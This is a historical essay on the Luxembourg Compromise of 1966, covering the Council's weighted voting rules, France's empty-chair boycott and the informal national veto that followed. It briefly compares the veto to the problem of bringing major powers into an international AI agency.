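# The Luxembourg Compromise and the vital-interest veto in European integration

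## How the Council of Ministers votes, and what a vital-interest veto is

The Luxembourg Compromise is a short statement on voting that the six governments of the European Economic Community agreed in January 1966. It ended France's boycott of the Community's meetings, which had begun the previous July. In it, the six recorded that they still disagreed about whether a majority could overrule a state when "very important interests" were at stake. For most of the next twenty years, ministers avoided votes that the treaty allowed, and a government that objected firmly enough could usually stop a decision, although no treaty gave it that power.

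A powerful state may refuse to join, or to stay in, a body where others can overrule it on something it cares about deeply. An international agency to set or verify rules for advanced AI would face the same difficulty, since it would achieve little without the United States and China. Whether the European veto could help there depends on how it worked, which in turn depends on how many votes each state held in the Council.

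### The Community of six

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded the Community by the Treaty of Rome, signed in March 1957 and in force from 1958. They wanted a common market with no customs duties or quotas among themselves, a single tariff towards the rest of the world, and free movement of workers, services and capital.

The Commission was the Community's executive. The governments jointly appointed its nine members for four years, and the members could take no instructions from any of those governments, according to the treaty text in CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* (1957). CVCE is a Luxembourg research archive on European integration. The Commission's main power was the right of proposal, which meant that in most fields the ministers could legislate only on a draft from the Commission.

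The Council of Ministers turned those drafts into law. Each government sent one of its members, and the states took turns holding the Presidency for six months each. The president called the meetings and controlled the voting. The historian Luuk van Middelaar writes in *Spanning the River* (2008) that, until July 1987, the president called votes on his own initiative and a majority of ministers could not force him to call one. A president who preferred to avoid a vote could therefore let the discussion continue.

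Much of the Council's business concerned the common agricultural policy, the plan to merge six national systems of farm support into one. The treaty allowed for common prices, subsidies, stockpiling, import controls and a shared fund to pay for them. Its stated aims included a fair standard of living for farmers and reasonable prices for consumers. These aims conflicted, so ministers had to negotiate figures such as the price of grain. According to CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)*, France had persuaded its partners to accept the policy only with great difficulty and feared that a majority might one day challenge it.

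### Twelve votes out of seventeen

The Council's default rule was a simple majority of its members, but for nearly every important power the treaty required either unanimity or a *qualified majority*, a weighted majority larger than half. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A Commission proposal needed twelve of these seventeen votes to pass by qualified majority.

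A group of states with six votes could therefore block a proposal, since the others had only eleven. Abstaining had the same effect as voting against, because the rule counted votes in favour. Under unanimity, by contrast, an abstention did not prevent adoption, so a state that wanted to stop a measure had to vote against it. The table shows the most important combinations.

| States that withhold support | Their votes | Votes left | Can the others adopt a Commission proposal? |
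|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4 | 13 | Yes |
| France and Luxembourg | 5 | 12 | Yes, with none to spare |
| France and Belgium | 6 | 11 | No |
| France and Germany | 8 | 9 | No |
| Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg | 5 | 12 | Yes, with none to spare |

France could be outvoted only if Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands all voted for a proposal, because together they had exactly the twelve votes needed to pass it. France could not block a proposal alone or with only Luxembourg's support, but the proposal failed if any of those four did not vote for it. France was therefore in a much stronger position than its lack of a veto suggests, provided that it could count on one of them.

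Luxembourg's vote could never change the result of a vote on a Commission proposal. The other five states each had an even number of votes, so their votes in favour could never add up to eleven, the only total at which one more vote would have made a difference.

The three small states had more protection when the Council could act without a Commission proposal, because the twelve votes then had to come from at least four members. France, Germany and Italy therefore needed the support of at least one small state, even if only Luxembourg. The drafters did not apply this condition to Commission proposals. A plausible reason, though not one they stated in the treaty, is that they expected the Commission, which had a duty to serve the general interest, not to propose measures that suited only the big three.

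Under Article 149, the ministers could amend a Commission proposal only by unanimous vote, even where twelve votes were enough to adopt it unchanged. Suppose the Commission proposed a grain price of 100, and five governments preferred 95 but the sixth preferred 100. The five could not adopt the lower price by outvoting the sixth. They could accept 100, adopt nothing, or persuade the Commission to change its proposal, which it was free to do until the Council had acted. Once the Commission moved to 95, twelve votes were enough to adopt that price.

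The treaty does not explain this rule either, but under it a majority could not rewrite a proposal at the minority's expense unless the Commission agreed. A state with few allies in the Council could therefore look to the Commission for help. The rule also made the Commission more powerful as majority voting spread. When a measure needed the approval of all six governments, the six could also amend it, so the Commission's draft was little more than a starting point. Once twelve votes were enough, the Commission could choose among the versions likely to win twelve, and a single government that liked its choice could prevent the others from changing it. At a press conference in February 1966, which CVCE quotes, the French president, Charles de Gaulle, spoke of the majority rule and "the associated extension of the Commission's powers" as one threat.

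### The change due on 1 January 1966

The founders phased in majority voting. They planned to build the common market over twelve years, in three stages of four years, and wrote many of the treaty's articles to require unanimity in the Council at first and a qualified majority later. Agriculture is the clearest case. Under Article 43, ministers had to agree unanimously on farm laws during the first two stages and could pass them by qualified majority after that. The third stage began on 1 January 1966. From then on, van Middelaar notes, majority voting would cover grain prices, trade agreements and the movement of capital.

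Qualified majority voting replaced unanimity for only some subjects on that date, although some short accounts, including CVCE's, describe a general switch. The Council could already decide some matters by qualified majority in the first years, such as rules against discrimination by nationality, and others still required unanimity after 1966, including any change in the number of commissioners. The date was so sensitive because of the particular subjects that changed over, above all farm policy.

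France could not legally delay the change on its own. Moving from the first stage to the second had required the Council to confirm that the Community had met its early objectives, and for the first two years a single government could delay that step. The move from the second stage to the third was automatic unless postponed, and under Article 8 postponement required a Commission proposal and the agreement of all six governments. Any one of France's partners could therefore block a postponement.

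The treaty gave farmers in an outvoted country one safeguard. The Council could replace a national market organisation by majority against a state's wishes only if the common system offered that state's producers equivalent guarantees of employment and living standards. But this safeguard covered the creation of a common market organisation, and de Gaulle was complaining about what might happen afterwards. According to van Middelaar, he warned at a press conference in September 1965 that a majority could at any time take away what France had already won in agriculture.

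By the arithmetic above, outvoting France would have required Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands to vote together. The worry had some basis, since the Italians were unhappy with the previous farm-finance deal and the Dutch habitually opposed French plans for Europe. Still, France needed only one of the four to side with it on any given vote. De Gaulle's objection makes more sense as one of principle, in that he did not want France's position to depend on finding that ally.

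### Formal vetoes, informal vetoes and vital-interest claims

A *formal veto* is a state's right under a treaty to block a decision without giving a reason. Each of the six member states had one wherever the Treaty of Rome required unanimity. Until the end of 1965, any minister could stop a farm regulation by voting against it, and it made no legal difference whether the reason was a grave national interest, a bargaining ploy or plain dislike.

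A *vital-interest claim* is a government's declaration, during a negotiation, that a decision touches a very important interest of its country and that the Council should not put the matter to a vote. The claim does not by itself prevent a vote.

If the other governments respect the claim, the claimant has an *informal veto*, which is a power to block that rests on the others' willingness not to vote rather than on a legal rule. British ministers, whose country joined in 1973 and relied on the arrangement, openly acknowledged how little legal basis it had. Roy Hattersley of the Foreign Office told Parliament in a written answer that the 1966 text was "not a treaty or a formal international agreement" and did not formally modify any article of the treaties (Hansard, 1974). Eight years later his successor Malcolm Rifkind said, "It is not a legal document" (Hansard, 1982). Scholars are less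 sure. *The legacy of the Luxembourg Compromise, 1966–1986*, from the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory, treats it as an open question whether the arrangement was purely political or had become a kind of customary law. For a government that hoped to use the veto, its legal status mattered less than whether the other ministers would refrain from voting.

An informal veto can take effect in two ways. The president may not call a vote, because he accepts the claim of vital interest or can see that the other governments do. Or he may call one, and governments that don't object to the measure itself abstain or vote against it out of solidarity, leaving too few votes in favour. In the Community of six, France needed only one such partner with two votes or more to block a proposal. The second route breaks no treaty rule, since the proposal fails under the ordinary count.

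*Not dead yet. Revisiting the 'Luxembourg Veto' and its Foundations* (2017), an editorial in the *European Constitutional Law Review*, defines the veto by the solidarity of a limited number of states, which informally undertake to support one another when one of them invokes a vital interest. On that view, the veto is not a right that a government can impose alone, but it does not need every state's consent either. It lasts as long as the states willing to give such support hold enough votes between them to block a decision.

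The Luxembourg Compromise of 1966 did not settle who may claim that a vital interest is at stake, who judges that claim, or what happens if the other governments vote anyway. The disputes that followed were about these questions.

Any member government could claim that a vital interest was at stake. France had demanded the veto, but the text referred to the interests of "one or more partners", and the other five members soon used the arrangement themselves, as did governments that joined later. The Commission and the Assembly had no part in it.

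The six did not define a very important interest or set up a procedure for arbitration, so in CVCE's reading each state was the judge of its own interests. Van Middelaar thinks they left out criteria deliberately, because fixed tests would have removed the room for political bargaining that the text had just created. But if the veto works only when other states go along with it, they also judge each claim and can reject it. In 2014 the British prime minister, David Cameron, sounded out whether a vital-interest claim could keep Jean-Claude Juncker from becoming president of the Commission. The French president, François Hollande, answered that the choice of a Commission president did not determine a country's future and so did not justify a veto, and Cameron's attempt failed.

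If the other states voted anyway and reached twelve votes, the decision became law. The outvoted state could ask the Court of Justice to annul it, but only on legal grounds such as a breach of the treaty or a misuse of power, not because it harmed a national interest. Going to court did not suspend the decision. If a government refused to apply it, the Commission or another member state could bring a case against that government before the Court.

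Beyond that point the majority had few means of enforcing its decision. The Community had no police, and the 1957 treaty attached no fine to a judgment against a state. Robert Marjolin, one of the two French commissioners at the time, later wrote in memoirs cited by van Middelaar that it would have been "conceivable, but absurd" for the five to outvote France and then sue it for disobedience, because the Community would have blown up. Maurice Couve de Murville, the French foreign minister, similarly asked whether the Commission or the member states would face German farmers if the Council set a grain price against Germany's will and the farmers revolted.

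## France's boycott of the Community, July 1965 to January 1966

The boycott grew out of a negotiation over how to pay for the common agricultural policy. In December 1964 the six governments agreed on a common price level for cereals. They then asked the Commission to propose, by 1 April 1965, how the Community should finance the policy until 1970, but the Commission's proposals went well beyond farm finance.

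### The Commission's package

The proposals, which CVCE dates to 31 March 1965, had three parts. A European fund would gradually take over the whole cost of farm support. The Community would have its own revenue, from levies on imported food and customs duties on industrial goods, instead of depending on contributions from national treasuries. The Assembly in Strasbourg, the forerunner of the European Parliament, would gain real power over the budget.

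In *The European Commissioners and the Empty Chair Crisis of 1965-66*, the historian Philip Bajon uses the Commission's archives to explain why the commissioners linked these subjects. They expected the common market to be complete by mid-1967. Goods could then enter at Rotterdam and travel on to Munich without further charge, so the Dutch treasury would have little claim to keep the duty. But national parliaments would have no control over money that went straight to the Community, and several would not ratify the change unless the Assembly gained some control instead.

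The Commission also had a tactical reason for putting the levies and the duties into one proposal. The levies would come mainly from France's partners, while France gained more than most from the spending, so the commissioners feared that France would accept the transfer of the levies and then obstruct the transfer of the duties. Under the proposal, the levies would move in 1967 and the duties in steps up to 1973. The French commissioner Robert Marjolin wanted to leave the duties for later. He also warned of "a great institutional battle" with France if the Commission increased the Assembly's powers. Walter Hallstein, the German president of the Commission, won the argument for the larger plan. According to Bajon, he thought it would raise the Commission's standing and still leave room to make concessions later.

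The new budget procedure would have weakened every government's control over spending. As van Middelaar describes it, the Assembly could amend the Council's draft budget by simple majority. If the Commission accepted the amendment, the Council could reverse it only if five of the six governments voted to do so. Belgium and Luxembourg could therefore have preserved an amendment that the other four opposed. France would have needed four allies to undo a budget amendment, whereas it needed only one sizeable ally to block an ordinary Commission proposal.

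Hallstein announced the plan to the Assembly on 24 March, before submitting it to the governments. This annoyed all of them, especially France, which held the Presidency until the end of June.

### The failed talks of 30 June

The arrangement for farm finance was about to expire, and a new five-year regulation was due on 1 July. Couve de Murville, the French foreign minister, chaired the ministers' talks in Brussels from 28 to 30 June. He argued that all six governments had promised to settle farm finance by the deadline and that nobody could attach conditions to that promise. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted to discuss the three parts of the package together.

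All three governments were under pressure from their parliaments, which wanted to regain at European level the influence they had lost at home. The governments were also unwilling to give France what it wanted without getting something in return, especially after de Gaulle vetoed Britain's application to join in January 1963. Italy did not want a long-term commitment. The Belgians and Luxembourgers looked for a middle way.

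On the evening of 30 June, Couve proposed limiting the discussion to how the six would share the cost. Only Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, supported him. Hallstein defended the whole package. Gerhard Schröder, the German foreign minister, reported that the Bundestag had voted unanimously that afternoon for a stronger Assembly, and he dismissed 1 July as an arbitrary date. A late French offer to meet Italy's concerns also failed.

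When ministers missed a deadline, they usually "stopped the clock" and negotiated through the night as though midnight had not come. Many present expected them to do so again, but Couve ended the meeting and at two in the morning told the press that a serious crisis had broken out.

De Gaulle recalled Jean-Marc Boegner, France's Permanent Representative to the Community. CVCE's short account of the crisis dates the recall to 1 July, but van Middelaar gives 6 July. The later date fits the documents better. Boegner was still sending telegrams from Brussels on 2 July, and Paris sent him instructions on 5 July, according to the list of papers in CVCE's *The empty chair crisis*.

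### What stopped and what continued

Those instructions covered French attendance at the Councils of the Economic Community and of Euratom, its sister organisation for nuclear energy. They also covered the Committee of Permanent Representatives, where ambassadors prepared the ministers' work, and some study groups. On 6 July the Councils announced that France did not intend to attend further meetings of the Six for the time being.

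France kept some ties to the Community during the boycott. Maurice Ulrich, a senior adviser in its Brussels mission, reported to Paris on 27 July about a meeting the foreign ministers of the other five member states had held the day before. On 1 October an office under the French prime minister drew up a list of Community decisions that needed to go ahead quickly despite the boycott.

Most of these routine decisions went through by *written procedure*, in which governments approve a text by correspondence instead of at a meeting. Pierre Werner of Luxembourg, who took over the Council Presidency in January 1966, described the system in CVCE's *Address given by Pierre Werner to the European Parliament (20 January 1966)*. The Council used it mainly to apply rules it had already adopted, to meet binding deadlines and to honour commitments to countries outside the Community. France took part in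 these decisions by giving its approval in writing. The table follows Werner's account.

| Subject | Position in January 1966 |
|---|---|
| Customs duties among the six | Cut by a further 10%; now 80% below the 1957 level for industrial goods and 65% below it for most farm goods |
| Common tariff towards other countries | National rates moved closer to it for farm goods; left as they were for industrial goods |
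| Farm finance | A compromise outlined without France, but no decision |
| Community budgets for 1966 | Drafts late and not yet with the Assembly |
| World trade talks | Slow progress, only partly because of the boycott |
| New policies and political decisions | Stopped |

France could stop new policies by staying away because many of them, including farm laws, still required unanimity. Under Article 148 of the Treaty of Rome, a member that was present or represented could abstain without preventing a unanimous decision, but a member that was neither present nor represented blocked the decision.

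On 1 July, de Gaulle told his ministers, "Our chair remains empty, every session is invalid." The other five governments disagreed, and on 13 July they met as the Council and declared the meeting valid. They argued that the treaty obliged every government to send a representative, so France was breaking the rules. They took no major decisions during the boycott, so they never seriously tested their claim that the Council could meet without France.

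### The positions of France and the Five

France had a great deal to lose from its boycott, which stopped work on the common agricultural policy. De Gaulle explained why France needed that policy on 9 September 1965, in remarks reproduced in CVCE's *Press conference held by Charles de Gaulle (9 September 1965)* (2012). If the common market did not include agriculture, he said, France would go on paying to support its own farmers. He argued that this burden was heavier for France than for its neighbours and would put French industry at a disadvantage just as tariffs were coming down.

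Despite the delay, France might still receive the money. By January the five were considering a financial regulation that would run from 1 July 1965, the day after the old arrangement ended. But France could not count on this until the Council adopted the regulation, which it could not do while France stayed away.

France had previously applied pressure without a boycott. De Gaulle recalled that in January 1962 it had agreed to move to the second stage of the common market only after its partners committed themselves to a farm settlement. France could not do this again in 1965, because the third stage would begin automatically.

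At the press conference de Gaulle also objected to majority voting, to the unanimity rule for amendments, and to the difficulty of removing commissioners, since all six governments had to agree to replace them. He said the Commission's plan would have given it a budget of up to four billion dollars, beyond the control of the states that supplied the money. He was willing to talk but set no date for France's return. On 20 October Couve told the French parliament that a farm-finance deal was no longer enough and that France wanted a "comprehensive revision" of the treaty.

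This hardening of French demands helped unite the other five, who had disagreed in July. Spaak had wanted to mediate between France and the rest until the Germans and the Dutch talked him out of it. Ludwig Erhard, the German chancellor, did not want to negotiate with de Gaulle before the German election on 19 September. Italy, which took over the Presidency in July, refused a French request to cancel the next Council session, while Belgium and Luxembourg doubted whether the five should meet without France.

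The five had a strong common interest in staying together, because de Gaulle preferred to deal with governments one at a time and could have played them off against one another if they had split. The demand for treaty revision also made it easier for them to agree, since all five wanted to keep the treaty, whatever they thought of Hallstein's package or the price of farm support.

On 25 and 26 October, France's five partners stated publicly that any solution had to respect the treaty, and invited France to a special Council meeting without the Commission. They also signed a secret declaration that they would not change the treaty, and showed it to the French. They made considerable concessions by excluding the Commission, the institution that de Gaulle had attacked most fiercely, and by starting work on the farm-finance settlement that France had wanted in June. But they refused to give up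 the treaty's rule that a majority could decide.

### The French presidential election

The Community crisis became an issue in France's presidential election in December. At the end of October, the main farmers' federation called on its members to vote against de Gaulle because it feared they would lose the subsidies they expected from Europe. Van Middelaar estimates that farmers made up about a fifth of the electorate. Business groups also wanted a quick end to the dispute.

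De Gaulle had expected to win outright in the first round of the presidential election on 5 December, but he received 44%. Jean Lecanuet, a little-known centrist with a strongly pro-European programme, took 15%, and François Mitterrand, the Socialist candidate, went through to the second round as "the candidate of Europe". De Gaulle then beat him with just over 55%.

Van Middelaar concludes that de Gaulle now knew that most French voters did not support his European policy. The election result does not establish this, since people had many reasons to vote for one of de Gaulle's five opponents. The farmers' campaign is stronger evidence. The boycott was supposed to protect French agriculture, but the farmers' federation thought it was putting their income at risk, and de Gaulle could no longer assume that the delay was politically harmless at home.

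Between the two rounds of the presidential election, de Gaulle let the other five member states know that France would accept their invitation. Bajon places the acceptance itself after the second round. De Gaulle still had complaints, and on 14 December he defended the boycott in a broadcast interview, which CVCE summarises in *Interview with General de Gaulle on the empty chair crisis*. The election made him more willing to return to negotiations, but when talks opened in January, France still wanted protection against being outvoted.

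### The dispute over de Gaulle's motives

Historians disagree about whether de Gaulle was mainly defending French sovereignty or French farm exports. If France cared mainly about agriculture, a firm guarantee on farm policy might have satisfied it, but if it objected to any foreign majority having power over it, only a general veto would have.

The argument that France boycotted the Community to protect its sovereignty rests partly on evidence from well before 1965. In May 1962 de Gaulle said publicly that a foreign majority could not force unwilling nations to obey, and he had already asked a minister to study how to neutralise the federal elements of the treaty. Couve recalled in 1988 that he and de Gaulle had discussed how to profit from the coming clash about a month before the June 1965 talks. On 28 July 1965 de Gaulle privately called the farm-finance dispute "an unexpected pretext".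 Van Middelaar takes this as evidence that the real aim was to prevent majority voting.

Couve's statement is good evidence, although he made it more than twenty years later, and it is a little odd that de Gaulle had prepared for a collision but had not expected the pretext for it. The sovereignty account also does not easily explain why de Gaulle had applied the treaty since 1958 and pressed so hard for a common farm policy, which gave the Community much of its work.

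The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik challenged this account in *De Gaulle Between Grain and Grandeur* (2000), complaining that almost all earlier studies treat de Gaulle as a visionary statesman. Replying to his critics, he argued that commercial interests were a "predominant and sufficient" motive for de Gaulle's policy on European integration. He relies on memoirs, interviews and records of cabinet discussions in which agriculture comes up far more often than grand strategy. On this reading, majority voting worried de Gaulle because a majority could undo the farm policy, directly or by making concessions in world trade talks.

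The September press conference gives this view some support. De Gaulle called the inclusion of agriculture a *sine qua non* and used agriculture as his example of what a majority might take from France. The economic historian Alan Milward also sided with Moravcsik about the boycott, despite reservations about the rest of his argument. In *A Comment on the Article by Andrew Moravcsik* (2000), he holds that the French government was ready to break the Community's supranational structure if it could not get a final agreement on the farm policy.

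But a farm agreement seems to have been close in June, and members of de Gaulle's cabinet thought so at the time. A government that wanted only the money could have kept negotiating past the deadline. French officials had also concluded, in a study prepared for de Gaulle in January 1965, that majority voting was unlikely to harm any vital French interest. It might even have helped France, since a majority could have pressed Germany to accept lower farm prices. De Gaulle may have distrusted this advice, or thought even a small risk to the farm policy too great, but the study makes it harder to explain the boycott by economic calculation alone.

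Scholars also dispute how far Moravcsik's sources support his argument. Lieshout, Segers and van der Vleuten (2004) subtitled their critique, *De Gaulle, Moravcsik, and The Choice for Europe*, "Soft Sources, Weak Evidence". *The Sources for Choice for Europe* (2019) re-examines the memoirs and biographies behind Moravcsik's earlier book, and part of it discusses the idea that de Gaulle deliberately hid his real aims. Readers should be cautious about that idea, because it allows a historian to discount whatever de Gaulle said about sovereignty. It also fits poorly with the 1965 press conference, where he discussed farm interests quite openly. Still, even the sceptical *De Gaulle, Moravcsik, and Europe* acknowledges that several of the sources point to agriculture as the main reason de Gaulle initially accepted the Community.

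Historians have not agreed on the matter either. In 2000, Milward wrote that other scholars had almost unanimously rejected Moravcsik's general interpretation. In a later article, *The New Revisionism*, Moravcsik claims that most scholars now accept it, though he is not a neutral judge.

N. Piers Ludlow's *Challenging French leadership in Europe* (1999) shifts attention from de Gaulle to the governments that opposed him. Ludlow argues that the crisis was a clash over the Community's programme and, more fundamentally, over who should lead it. In his account, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were challenging French leadership. This explains why the three governments refused in June to give France a farm settlement by itself, a question both other accounts tend to neglect. It explains less well why France responded by leaving the Council for seven months instead of continuing to bargain there.

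The most convincing explanation combines France's farm interests with de Gaulle's objection to being outvoted at all. Farm interests explain why France needed the Community and why a long absence was dangerous for him. They do not fully explain why he raised his demands in September, when the Commission's package had already failed and farm finance was still open to negotiation. His objection to being outvoted seems necessary to explain that. A guarantee limited to agriculture would probably have made a settlement easier without ending the dispute over voting.

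### The leverage of an absent member

France had leverage because it was already a member. The others needed its consent for many decisions, so it could block those decisions by not attending. A state that has never joined an organisation can make it less useful by staying out, but it has no vote to withhold and cannot stop the members from deciding among themselves. A member can also obstruct while attending, as Britain did in 1996 when it refused its consent to decisions that required unanimity.

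The boycott hurt the Commission first. Its package had failed by July, and the governments then negotiated largely without the Commission. The other five governments were harder to pressure. They could keep the existing common market running, and by meeting as the Council they denied de Gaulle the separate talks he wanted. France kept cutting its tariffs and approving routine decisions in writing, which made a threat to leave the Community less believable. The boycott also made French farmers wait longer for a settlement.

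France's position also weakened on 1 January 1966, when farm laws moved to majority voting. The five then had enough votes to pass them even if France stayed away. They had good reason not to try, since France might have left the Community. But de Gaulle could no longer be certain that his boycott would protect the farm policy, which he cared about most, and in January he sent Couve to Luxembourg.

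## What the six governments agreed in Luxembourg, and how it became a habit

Couve de Murville met the ministers of the other five governments in Luxembourg's town hall on 17 and 18 January 1966. They met without the Commission, as the five had offered in October, and outside Brussels, as France wanted. Pierre Werner, Luxembourg's prime minister and foreign minister, chaired the meeting.

### The two meetings

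Couve no longer demanded a revision of the treaty, but he wanted the governments to agree among themselves not to use its majority rule in some cases. Pescatore's *Deliberations of the Luxembourg Extraordinary Council* (1966), written as the senior official in Luxembourg's foreign ministry, gives Couve's proposed wording, under which the Council would take no majority decision "if one of the Member States so requests". In the European Economic Community's *Final Communiqué of the extraordinary session of the Council* (1966), the French proposal requires that the state make the request because the question is vitally important to it. Even then, the state itself would have decided whether the question was that important.

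Emilio Colombo, who led the Italian delegation, objected that a government could then block even a minor matter simply by making a declaration. He and Paul-Henri Spaak of Belgium offered narrower guarantees. Colombo was willing to keep unanimity for questions that the Council should have settled unanimously before 1966 but had not, and for changes to decisions it had already taken unanimously. He wanted any special arrangement to end with the transitional period, at the end of 1969. Spaak suggested a method borrowed from parliamentary procedure. If a proposal affected a vital interest of one or two states, the Council would consider it up to three times to seek unanimity, then vote if that failed.

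Couve turned down Spaak's plan because it still ended in a vote. Colombo's proposal to protect past decisions would have answered de Gaulle's complaint of September 1965 almost exactly, since it would have stopped a majority from undoing what France had already won in agriculture. But the German and Dutch ministers thought it would be very hard to apply, and Couve wanted a guarantee that also covered new decisions. Werner said that one side feared the abuse of a majority and the other the abuse of a veto.

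The ministers met again on 28 and 29 January, after two days of preparatory talks among their ambassadors. They dealt with the Commission first and came to voting on the second afternoon. Werner (1991) recalls in his memoirs, *Pierre Werner, Luxembourg and European meanderings*, that seven or eight proposals were then under discussion. He and two colleagues had written a working draft, the "Luxembourg document". According to CVCE, first Schröder and the Dutch foreign minister, Joseph Luns, and then Colombo and Spaak revised this draft, using wording that all five had accepted. France therefore had one text to negotiate over instead of five.

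The five were ready to promise to take vital interests seriously, but not to keep negotiating until everyone agreed, and France would accept nothing less. Spaak and Luns then suggested that the ministers announce their disagreement in words that would let the Community resume its work. Luns's support helped because he had been one of France's firmest opponents and had hinted in London that the five might carry on without France. The ministers reached agreement around midnight.

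### The voting text, clause by clause

The agreement on voting has four clauses. The first applied when the Council could decide by majority vote on a Commission proposal but "very important interests of one or more partners" were at stake. The ministers of all six governments then had to try, "within a reasonable time", to find solutions that every member could adopt. These solutions also had to take account of the other members' interests and the Community's, in line with the general aims in Article 2 of the treaty.

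This was only a duty to try, so a government that negotiated seriously met it even if the talks failed. The ministers left the time limit vague after Couve rejected Spaak's three readings. Since the president decided when to call a vote, in practice he would also decide when a reasonable time had passed. The French delegation had wanted to add that agreement was needed to avoid serious difficulties, which sounded like a threat of another boycott. Van Middelaar notes that it dropped the phrase.

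In the second clause, France alone stated its view that where very important interests were at stake, discussion "must be continued until unanimous agreement is reached". The clause does not use the word "veto", but ministers who must keep talking until everyone agrees cannot outvote a state that holds out. France had nevertheless given ground since the first meeting. Couve had asked for a commitment from the whole Council but got only a statement of his own government's opinion. Van Middelaar reads it as an announcement that France would use a veto whether or not the others recognised one. He quotes a Dutch official who put this more harshly: "Five partners established that the sixth would violate the treaty."

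In the third clause, the six noted that they had "a divergence of views on what should be done" if they failed to reach complete agreement. This let the five tell their parliaments that the treaty was intact, while France could say that it had never agreed to be outvoted. The clause favoured the five in law, because the treaty's voting rule still applied and twelve votes were enough. But France had the advantage in practice, because it only had to object, while the five would have had to call a vote and risk another crisis.

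The last clause ended the boycott. The six agreed that their disagreement did not prevent the Community from resuming its work "in accordance with the normal procedure". Some lawyers read the word "normal" as a French admission that the boycott had been irregular. Van Middelaar finds this too preachy. He thinks the phrase refers to the unusual way the five had worked without France, and so acknowledges that the Community had continued to exist. Both interpretations depend heavily on one word. It may simply have meant that France would take its seat again and that the Council would return to Brussels, with the Commission present.

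### Farm policy and the Commission

The ministers made a firmer promise about agriculture. They agreed to decide by "common consent" on farm finance, on market rules for fruit and vegetables, sugar, and oils and fats, and on common prices for products such as milk, beef and rice. A government could therefore block any of these decisions without claiming a vital interest. The British government explained in Hansard in 1974 that all these questions had been under discussion before 1 July 1965, so the list was a version of Colombo's proposal for unfinished business.

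Germany apparently asked for this promise, according to *Note from the European Commission concerning the Luxembourg Extraordinary Council* (Noël, 1966), a confidential report by the Commission's executive secretary. Unanimity protected France from a farm settlement on bad terms, but it also allowed Germany or Italy to hold up the settlement France wanted.

France had brought ten complaints about the Commission, which the ministers reduced to seven milder points. Before adopting an especially important proposal, the Commission was to consult the governments through their ambassadors. In March 1965 Hallstein had made proposals public before the governments received them, and the Commission was not to do so again. Foreign ambassadors would present their credentials to the presidents of both the Council and the Commission. The ministers dropped France's complaints about over-detailed laws and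 its demand that commissioners stay neutral in public about national policies. The Council could not impose the seven points alone, because Article 162 of the treaty required the Council and the Commission to agree on how they would cooperate.

### What the ministers left open

The text on voting has several gaps, and in most cases a minister had offered to fill them during the talks.

| Question | Positions in January 1966 | Agreed text |
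|---|---|---|
| Which interests count? | Couve thought it impractical to list the cases | "Very important interests", with no definition |
| Who judges a claim? | Under Couve's wording, the state that makes it | No provision |
| How long must talks last? | Spaak: up to three readings | "A reasonable time" |
| What follows deadlock? | Spaak: a majority vote; Couve: no vote | A recorded disagreement |
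| When does the arrangement end? | Colombo: by the end of the transitional period | No end date |

The lack of a judge was the most useful gap for a government that wanted to stretch the arrangement. It would have been hard to fill, because France was unlikely to let a court decide what its vital interests were, and the other five governments could hardly ask a court to supervise an exception they did not accept.

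At a press conference on 21 February, which CVCE reproduces, de Gaulle praised the agreement and said it was up to each government to decide whether joint action was compatible with its country's essential interests. The four clauses neither give governments this right nor deny it, but de Gaulle had now stated the French interpretation publicly as though all six had accepted it.

### Legal status

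Werner told the press that the statements were "declarations of intent of a political nature". Noël pointed out to the commissioners that the ministers had made declarations within the Council and had not adopted Council decisions. The ministers could not have gone much further without their parliaments. Colombo and Spaak had both insisted at the first meeting that ministers had no power to change the treaty among themselves.

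The British government took the same view. When a member of Parliament asked in 1982 which article of the Treaty of Rome the text came under, Rifkind named none and replied that it "is not a legal document" (Hansard). According to *Luxembourg compromise*, an entry in the reference guide of the EU agency Eurofound, neither the Commission nor the Court of Justice ever recognised the arrangement.

Scholars still disagree about whether practice later gave the Compromise more force. Van Middelaar leans towards calling it a *constitutional convention*, a rule that politicians treat as binding although courts do not enforce it. That seems a better description than customary law, which normally requires both a steady practice and a shared belief that the law demands it. The governments developed a steady practice, but in 1966 five of them put on record that they did not share France's view.

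### From a recorded disagreement to a working veto

Van Middelaar traces the change to the first time France claimed that a measure with majority support threatened one of its vital interests. The other five governments gave way, which set a precedent for the position France had announced in the second clause. The five had agreed not to invoke the text, but they soon used it too, because every government could expect to be in a minority some day. A minister who respected a colleague's objection on sugar could hope that the colleague would respect a later objection on transport.

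Governments rarely made a formal claim of vital interest. Van Middelaar estimates that they did so perhaps ten times in fifteen years. Usually a minister only had to object, without declaring a vital interest or explaining what it was. The president saw that the Council was not unanimous and did not call a vote, so the proposal remained undecided. He also had his own reason to avoid a vote, since another state would hold the chair within months and his government might then be the one objecting.

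These silent objections make uses of the veto hard to count. In June 1982 a member of Parliament asked the British government to list every official use of the compromise since January 1979. The Foreign Office minister Douglas Hurd replied in Hansard that on many occasions the Council had deferred decisions it could have taken by majority, because at least one state opposed them. He could not clearly separate formal claims from tacit ones.

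The number of Council votes gives a rough idea of how strong the habit was. Van Middelaar cites the Belgian diplomat Jean De Ruyt, who counted between six and ten votes from 1966 to 1974 (about one a year), about 35 from 1975 to 1979 (about seven a year) and about 90 from 1980 to 1984 (about eighteen a year). The arrangement was therefore strongest in its first decade and had begun to loosen well before the treaties changed.

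Ministers had sought unanimity before 1966 as well, so the low numbers do not prove that governments were constantly blocking one another. Spaak said at the first Luxembourg meeting that the Council had always reached unanimity on important questions, including cereal prices. The compromise let this habit continue after the date when the treaty would have allowed a majority to end it. *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision making* (2024) also reports evidence against the usual picture of a "veto culture".

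The first clause of the 1966 text covered very important interests, but according to CVCE, governments came to use the arrangement over sometimes minor issues, until unanimity was the normal way of deciding. Colombo had pointed out this danger. Blocked proposals piled up because ministers did not vote them down. Reformers suggested that a government using the veto should give its reasons in writing, so that it would have to answer publicly for the deadlock, which would have made casual objections harder.

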